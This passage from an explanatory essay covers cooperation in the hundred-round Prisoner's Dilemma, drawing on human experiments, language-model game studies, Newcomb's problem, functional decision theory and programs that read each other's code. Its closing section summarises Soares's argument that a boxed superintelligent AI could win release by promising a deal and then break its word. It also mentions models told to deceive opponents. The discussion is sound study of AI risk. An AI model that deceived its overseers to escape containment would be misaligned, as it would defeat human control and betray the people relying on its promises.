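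Both processes appear in the easy eight-round game. As students played more games, the first defection initially came later among all pairs, but it came earlier among pairs who had both cooperated in round one. Among those pairs, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier every ten games. At that rate, the unraveling had not reached round one after thirty games, and nearly 90 percent of students still cooperated in that round.

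To see where this might lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games. By the end of the simulation, cooperation in the easy eight-round game was still above 80 percent in the first round, but only 20 percent in round four and 9 percent in round five. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. The forecast depends on people continuing to learn as they did during an hour and a half in a laboratory.

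Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer experiment with real people. They recruited 94 players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. First defections moved to earlier rounds, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players were conditional cooperators who never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount. There were enough of them to stop the unraveling partway, a possibility Selten and Stoecker had allowed for in 1986.

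Some later experiments examined what players thought about each other. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) had teams of two play the game and studied their discussions. The teams tried to guess when the other side would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that the other side might be doing the same. Kagel and McGee interpreted this as a failure of common knowledge of rationality. Caleb Cox and colleagues (2015) tested whether cooperation depends on uncertainty about the opponent, using a version in which one player moves first. They showed first movers how their opponents had behaved in an earlier experiment, and cooperation increased. The usual reputation explanation predicts a decrease, because it relies on a rational player being able to hide that it is rational. People seem to make a rough guess about when the opponent will defect and respond to it without reasoning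 further about what the opponent expects.

### Language models in round ten

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current round, so the models had the information needed for backward induction. These are the cooperation rates for five of the models in ten-round games.

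| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These figures pool four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with public goods games and other social dilemmas. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Some of the pooled games have no dominant choice, so cooperating in round ten isn't always a mistake by classical standards. In one, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if together they take too much, so restraint can be in a player's own interest.

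The larger models also played only against scripted opponents such as Tit for Tat, constant defection and random choice, with one run for each opponent in each game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after one had defected. Its 56.9 percent cooperation rate in round ten is therefore probably due more to the mix of opponents than to any hesitation over the last round. Notably, its cooperation did not fall between rounds nine and ten.

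Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play with the reputation-building in the model of Kreps and colleagues, but there is a simpler explanation. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best reply to a script that plays Tit for Tat or grim trigger, whatever anyone believes about reputations. Working this out takes one step of backward induction. A second step would have led Gemini 3 Pro to defect in round nine as well.

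GPT-5 Nano came closest to the classical answer, but a model can defect constantly without reasoning backward from the last round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied five small open models and includes some of their reasoning. In a thirty-round game against a scripted opponent, Qwen3-8B let p be the probability that the opponent would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 points and cooperating 3p, and defected. This is the dominance argument for a single round, and it ignores the later rounds. Jung and colleagues then reminded the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents widened from 53 percentage points to 80. If the model had defected because it reasoned backward from the last round, it should already have taken the later rounds into account without the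 reminder.

Smaller models can also play differently because a game has an end, yet not adjust their play as the end approaches. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the fund returned 0.4 to each of the four players, so a player always earned more by keeping them. Human contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

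The largest of these models contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when the prompt marked the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that the models associate a type of game with a level of cooperation rather than working backward from the last round. This finding need not conflict with Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in round ten, since Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models.

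Such tests are easy to get wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own study, first released in March 2026, in which seven models played a fifteen-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They had originally compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction, but withdrew the comparison because the prompts had never told the models how many rounds there would be.

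The recorded data also showed cooperation falling to 76 percent, much as it would if cooperation were unraveling. Most of that decline came from one model, Kimi K2, which often reached its output limit before giving an answer. The software recorded these empty answers as defections in 1,498 of 1,920 moves. Among valid answers, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round fifteen.

Later comparisons with people suggest that models are poor substitutes for human players. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) takes a human cooperation range of 20 to 50 percent from Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, and found that every model either cooperated much more than that or never cooperated. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used a hundred rounds, as Yudkowsky does, and found that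 models generally cooperated more than people, especially when their opponents kept changing. This difference in overall cooperation is not by itself a test of backward induction.

Affonso's results give little basis for guessing how models released since his tests would play. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models.

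### From what players do to what they should do

A classical game theorist can accept all of these results. Backward induction shows what players will do if certain premises hold, and Kagel and McGee's teams plainly lacked one of them, common knowledge of rationality. Their cooperation is evidence against using the theory to predict people, but not against the theorem. For the same reason, the unraveling in the laboratory doesn't vindicate the theorem. Over dozens of games, students learned to defect earlier because they met opponents who defected. Humanity and the Paperclipper play only one game, so they can't learn this way.

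The experiments are more useful for choosing a strategy against a particular kind of opponent. Embrey and colleagues estimated which strategy would have earned the most against the students who took part. In the easy eight-round game, the best strategy was to start defecting in round seven or eight the first time the students played, and in round five or six the last time. In the difficult eight-round game, constant defection was always best, although about half the students opened by cooperating. A player who knew only that the game had eight rounds could not have known which strategy to use. Anyone who uses these results to choose a strategy against the Paperclipper also has to explain why it would play like the New York students.

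The stakes also differ. In most of the New York sessions a point was worth 0.3 cents, so a student who defected against a cooperator in the last round under the easy payoffs gained 3.6 cents, while humanity would gain a million lives. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the break-even probability unchanged, so a player who maximizes expected lives should treat the two cases alike, but people may not. Those who would give up a few cents to avoid betraying a partner might not give up a million lives, but they might also be more anxious to avoid a hundred rounds of mutual defection when that would mean a hundred million fewer lives saved.

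The payments may also not reflect everything the players cared about. Some of Mao's steady cooperators may have preferred not to betray another person, which is the kind of sympathy that Yudkowsky invented the Paperclipper to rule out. The problem is worse with language models, because nobody pays them and the points are only numbers in a prompt. Affonso suggests that training may have instilled a value that leads the Claude models to cooperate in round ten. In that case, the points don't measure what the models are pursuing, and cooperating in the last round may be perfectly rational. But Affonso grants that the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction, which would make their cooperation a failure to work out the game.

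## Cooperation between agents that predict each other

Yudkowsky questioned a premise shared by all the explanations of cooperation so far, that defecting gets a better result in round 100. When Gowder sent him to the literature on backward induction, he replied that his position was already settled. He would cooperate with the Paperclipper if he thought it would take one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where he was the predictor. A reader asked whether this applied only to the first round. Yudkowsky answered that it applied equally to every round, as long as the Paperclipper behaved as he expected. Otherwise, he said, he might well switch to Tit for Tat.

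### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the chooser to take only that box. Otherwise, she left it empty.

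Causal decision theorists take both boxes because they hold that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The predictor has already gone, and the second box adds $1,000 whether the opaque one is full or empty. David Lewis defended this view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that people have no choice about getting the million, whether or not it is in the box. One-boxers point out that people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

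Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Yudkowsky's payoffs fit this description exactly. In each round, humanity saves 2 million lives if the Paperclipper cooperates, plus another 1 million if humanity defects. The Paperclipper's move therefore determines whether humanity's opaque box holds 2 million lives or none, while the transparent box always holds 1 million. Cooperating means leaving the transparent box behind. The Paperclipper faces the same choice in paperclips, with humanity's move determining what is in its opaque box.

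Yudkowsky's condition follows from this. He is the predictor, and he fills the Paperclipper's opaque box by cooperating. He does so only if he expects the Paperclipper to cooperate too, which amounts to leaving the transparent box. His predictions could be wrong fairly often and the Paperclipper would still have reason to cooperate, although one commenter thought it would have to believe him omnipotent.

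### How good the prediction must be

Let q be the probability that the Paperclipper's move matches humanity's, whichever move humanity makes. Cooperating saves an expected 2q million lives. Defecting saves 1 million if the moves match and 3 million if they don't, for an expected q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q million. Cooperating is better when q is above 3/4. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is only 50.05 percent, because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million.

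Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what they would expect on learning that they had done it, accept this calculation. Causal decision theorists reject it because humanity can't affect the Paperclipper's move. They assign the same probability, r, to the Paperclipper cooperating whether humanity cooperates or defects. Cooperating then saves an expected 2r million lives and defecting saves 2r + 1 million, so defecting saves a million more whatever r is.

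Even someone who accepts q can misuse it. Suppose the Paperclipper cooperates nine times out of ten regardless of what humanity does. It will match a cooperative humanity 90 percent of the time, but humanity should still defect, because humanity gains nothing by cooperating. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if the Paperclipper is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when humanity cooperates than when humanity defects.

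A later commenter made the case for cooperating depend on two probabilities. The first, c, is the probability that the Paperclipper cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, rather than always defecting. The second, p, is the probability that it predicts humanity correctly. The commenter's formulas favour cooperating when c is above 1/(4p − 2). If the Paperclipper predicts perfectly, c must exceed 50 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, c must exceed 62.5 percent, and if it is right only 75 percent of the time, no value of c is high enough.

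### A hundred matching moves

If both players must follow the same policy for all hundred rounds, cooperating throughout saves 200 million lives. Cooperating for ninety-nine rounds and then defecting saves 199 million, because the Paperclipper also defects in the last round. The backward induction starts from the option of saving 201 million, which requires humanity to defect alone in the last round. A shared policy rules that option out, so the induction cannot start.

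If the players only probably match, the choice in round 100 depends on the same threshold of three quarters. Ninety-nine rounds of mutual cooperation are weaker evidence of a match than they look, because a Paperclipper playing Tit for Tat would have produced the same record, and humanity should defect against Tit for Tat in round 100. Yudkowsky's fallback doesn't help, because he would switch only if the Paperclipper did something unexpected.

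In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) gave a general reason to expect rational players to make the same choice, which he called superrationality. Two children who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone settles what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, all rational players must likewise reach the same answer, so they should pick the one that is best when everyone gives it. He tested this by asking twenty friends to choose one move to play against all the others. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were defections, including one from Robert Axelrod, who ran the Tit for Tat tournaments.

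Hofstadter's friends all wanted money, but humanity and the Paperclipper want different things. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there is therefore no obvious sense in which their choices are "the same". Another replied that their decision processes could still be isomorphic, or identical in structure. The Paperclipper might think just as we do, with paperclips in place of our values.

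The payoffs support this reply, since swapping lives and paperclips leaves the table unchanged. A procedure that used only the table would therefore give both players the same move. But the reply also assumes that a mind divides neatly into goals and a method of pursuing them, and that the Paperclipper shares humanity's method. The reply's defender admitted not knowing what to do against a more realistic Paperclipper with an unknown algorithm.

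### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky was already calling his approach "timeless decision theory" in comments in 2008. In his later summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, agents should choose as though they controlled the output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presented this as an extension of causal decision theory under which agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with each other in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. It is one of what are now called logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

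Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed the idea using an agent who plays against her psychological twin. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms but know that they reason the same way. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's. A functional decision theorist asks what their shared reasoning should conclude. She cooperates because if it leads to cooperation, both get $1 million rather than $1,000.

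Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum. A good predictor is in a similar position because she has a working model of the chooser's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

Functional decision theorists don't apply this reasoning to every correlation. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, evidential decision theorists refrain from smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion. Functional decision theorists smoke, because the lesion doesn't work by predicting their choice. In the hundred-round game, they would likewise accept a high q only if it came from shared reasoning or prediction.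 If humanity and the Paperclipper merely tended to behave alike for some unrelated reason, functional decision theorists would defect.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published the objections he had raised when refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He called its advice in the twin case "insane", though he granted that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises. His technical objection is harder to dismiss. The theory requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition, so it would be true that if my procedure returned *defect*, the Paperclipper would defect, and equally true that it would cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions.

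Schwarz would rather build a causal decision theorist who cares about others, but caring about others doesn't solve the dilemma with the Paperclipper. In the comments, a reader argued that agents who follow functional decision theory do worse mainly in situations that a reliable predictor makes rare or impossible. Schwarz agreed that selfish agents of this kind often do better on average, but he preferred to judge whether a choice is rational by who does better in a given problem, however the problem came about.

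In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill questions whether there is any fact about when two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same thing there as here, but does the same sums as ours if the convention is reversed. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation decides between the two. This complicates the claim that humanity and the Paperclipper have isomorphic decision processes, because someone has to say which of the Paperclipper's states corresponds to "cooperate". The game's payoffs supply a natural translation, but they don't show that the reasoning behind the moves is the same.

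MacAskill's most vivid case has two open boxes. Taking the left one sets off a bomb that burns the chooser to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the chooser to take the right box. Functional decision theorists take the left box anyway, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill considers this absurd when the chooser can see the bomb. Abram Demski, who researches such theories, replied that the story implies a range of possible outcomes and that one should judge a policy across all of them, using the probabilities from before the chooser looked. Demski also thought that the puzzle about algorithms was a problem for other decision theories too, and that functional decision theorists were at least facing it.

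MacAskill proposes keeping causal decision theory and applying it to characters as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is. Yudkowsky's post leaves open whether the Paperclipper can tell what sort of agent humanity is.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists can avoid the dispute over "the same algorithm" by letting each player submit a computer program that reads the other's source code before it moves. Defection no longer dominates, because a player's choice of program can affect what the other program does, so even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

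The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. R. P. McAfee and J. V. Howard independently proposed versions of it in the 1980s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observed in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that those two versions would have defected against each other because they were written in different languages. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other and never finish.

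LaVictoire and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as those axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

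They do cooperate, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument then has four steps:

1. From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic can prove that if B is provable then A is true, and that if A is provable then B is true.
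2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By the first step, A and B are then both true. So Peano arithmetic can prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".

Given enough time to search, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too. The two programs can be written in different programming languages. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result for FairBot in an unpublished 2012 draft.

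FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot would score more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a second proof, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot, which passes this test. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that requires showing that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't show this itself because it can't prove its own consistency.

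With Yudkowsky's payoffs, humanity would save the following numbers of lives in one round, in millions.

| Humanity's program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

None of the four does better than PrudentBot against any of these opponents. That could change with other opponents, such as one that punished programs for exploiting CooperateBot. Two FairBots or two PrudentBots that treated each round as a new game would cooperate in all hundred rounds, including the last. But two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

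Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) brought these games closer to practice in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They used the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two programs of FairBot's type still cooperate if the limit is high enough. They also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a model of evolution where the more successful programs spread. With no transparency, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

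Language models can predict what a strategy will do from its code, without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names. We can't use this figure for q, because predicting these strategies is easier than predicting an opponent that is trying to predict you.

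Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten-round games and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. The copies told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. In a 2013 tournament between human programmers, however, program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

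### What humanity can see of the Paperclipper

The players in Yudkowsky's post don't exchange source code. One commenter wanted the Paperclipper to be able to verify that humanity was playing Tit for Tat through the last round, but couldn't see how it would do so from another universe. LaVictoire and colleagues asked whether their theorems meant that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single round, and answered "no, not yet". Their theorems assumed that agents could exchange code with perfect reliability and carry out computations that may be intractable.

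Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, warned in 2022 against expecting kindness from agents that follow such theories. A paperclip maximizer that follows one cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. If someone fills Newcomb's opaque box without regard to any prediction, the maximizer takes both boxes. It also defects against a player who would cooperate whatever it did, unless it expects to lose paperclips elsewhere by defecting.

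Soares was writing about the hope that a superintelligent AI would leave humanity a share of the universe as part of a bargain. He argued that humans with nothing to trade give it no reason to do so. Even if they could keep it locked up and offer it release, the bargain would work only if their decision depended on whether it would keep its promise. If they can't read its mind, they might guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will hand over half the universe, and let it out. They would have released an AI that planned to break its promise on the same guess, so the AI gains nothing by being honest and gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its word.

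Humanity is better placed in the hundred-round game, because its cooperation gives the Paperclipper two extra paperclips in every round. For ninety-nine rounds, humanity doesn't have to predict the Paperclipper's move, since it can respond in the next round. In round 100 it can rely only on its prediction. If the Paperclipper can tell that humanity is guessing, it gains a paperclip by defecting, and humanity should expect it to. Both sides would then defect in round 100 whatever happened in round 99, and the unraveling could begin again.
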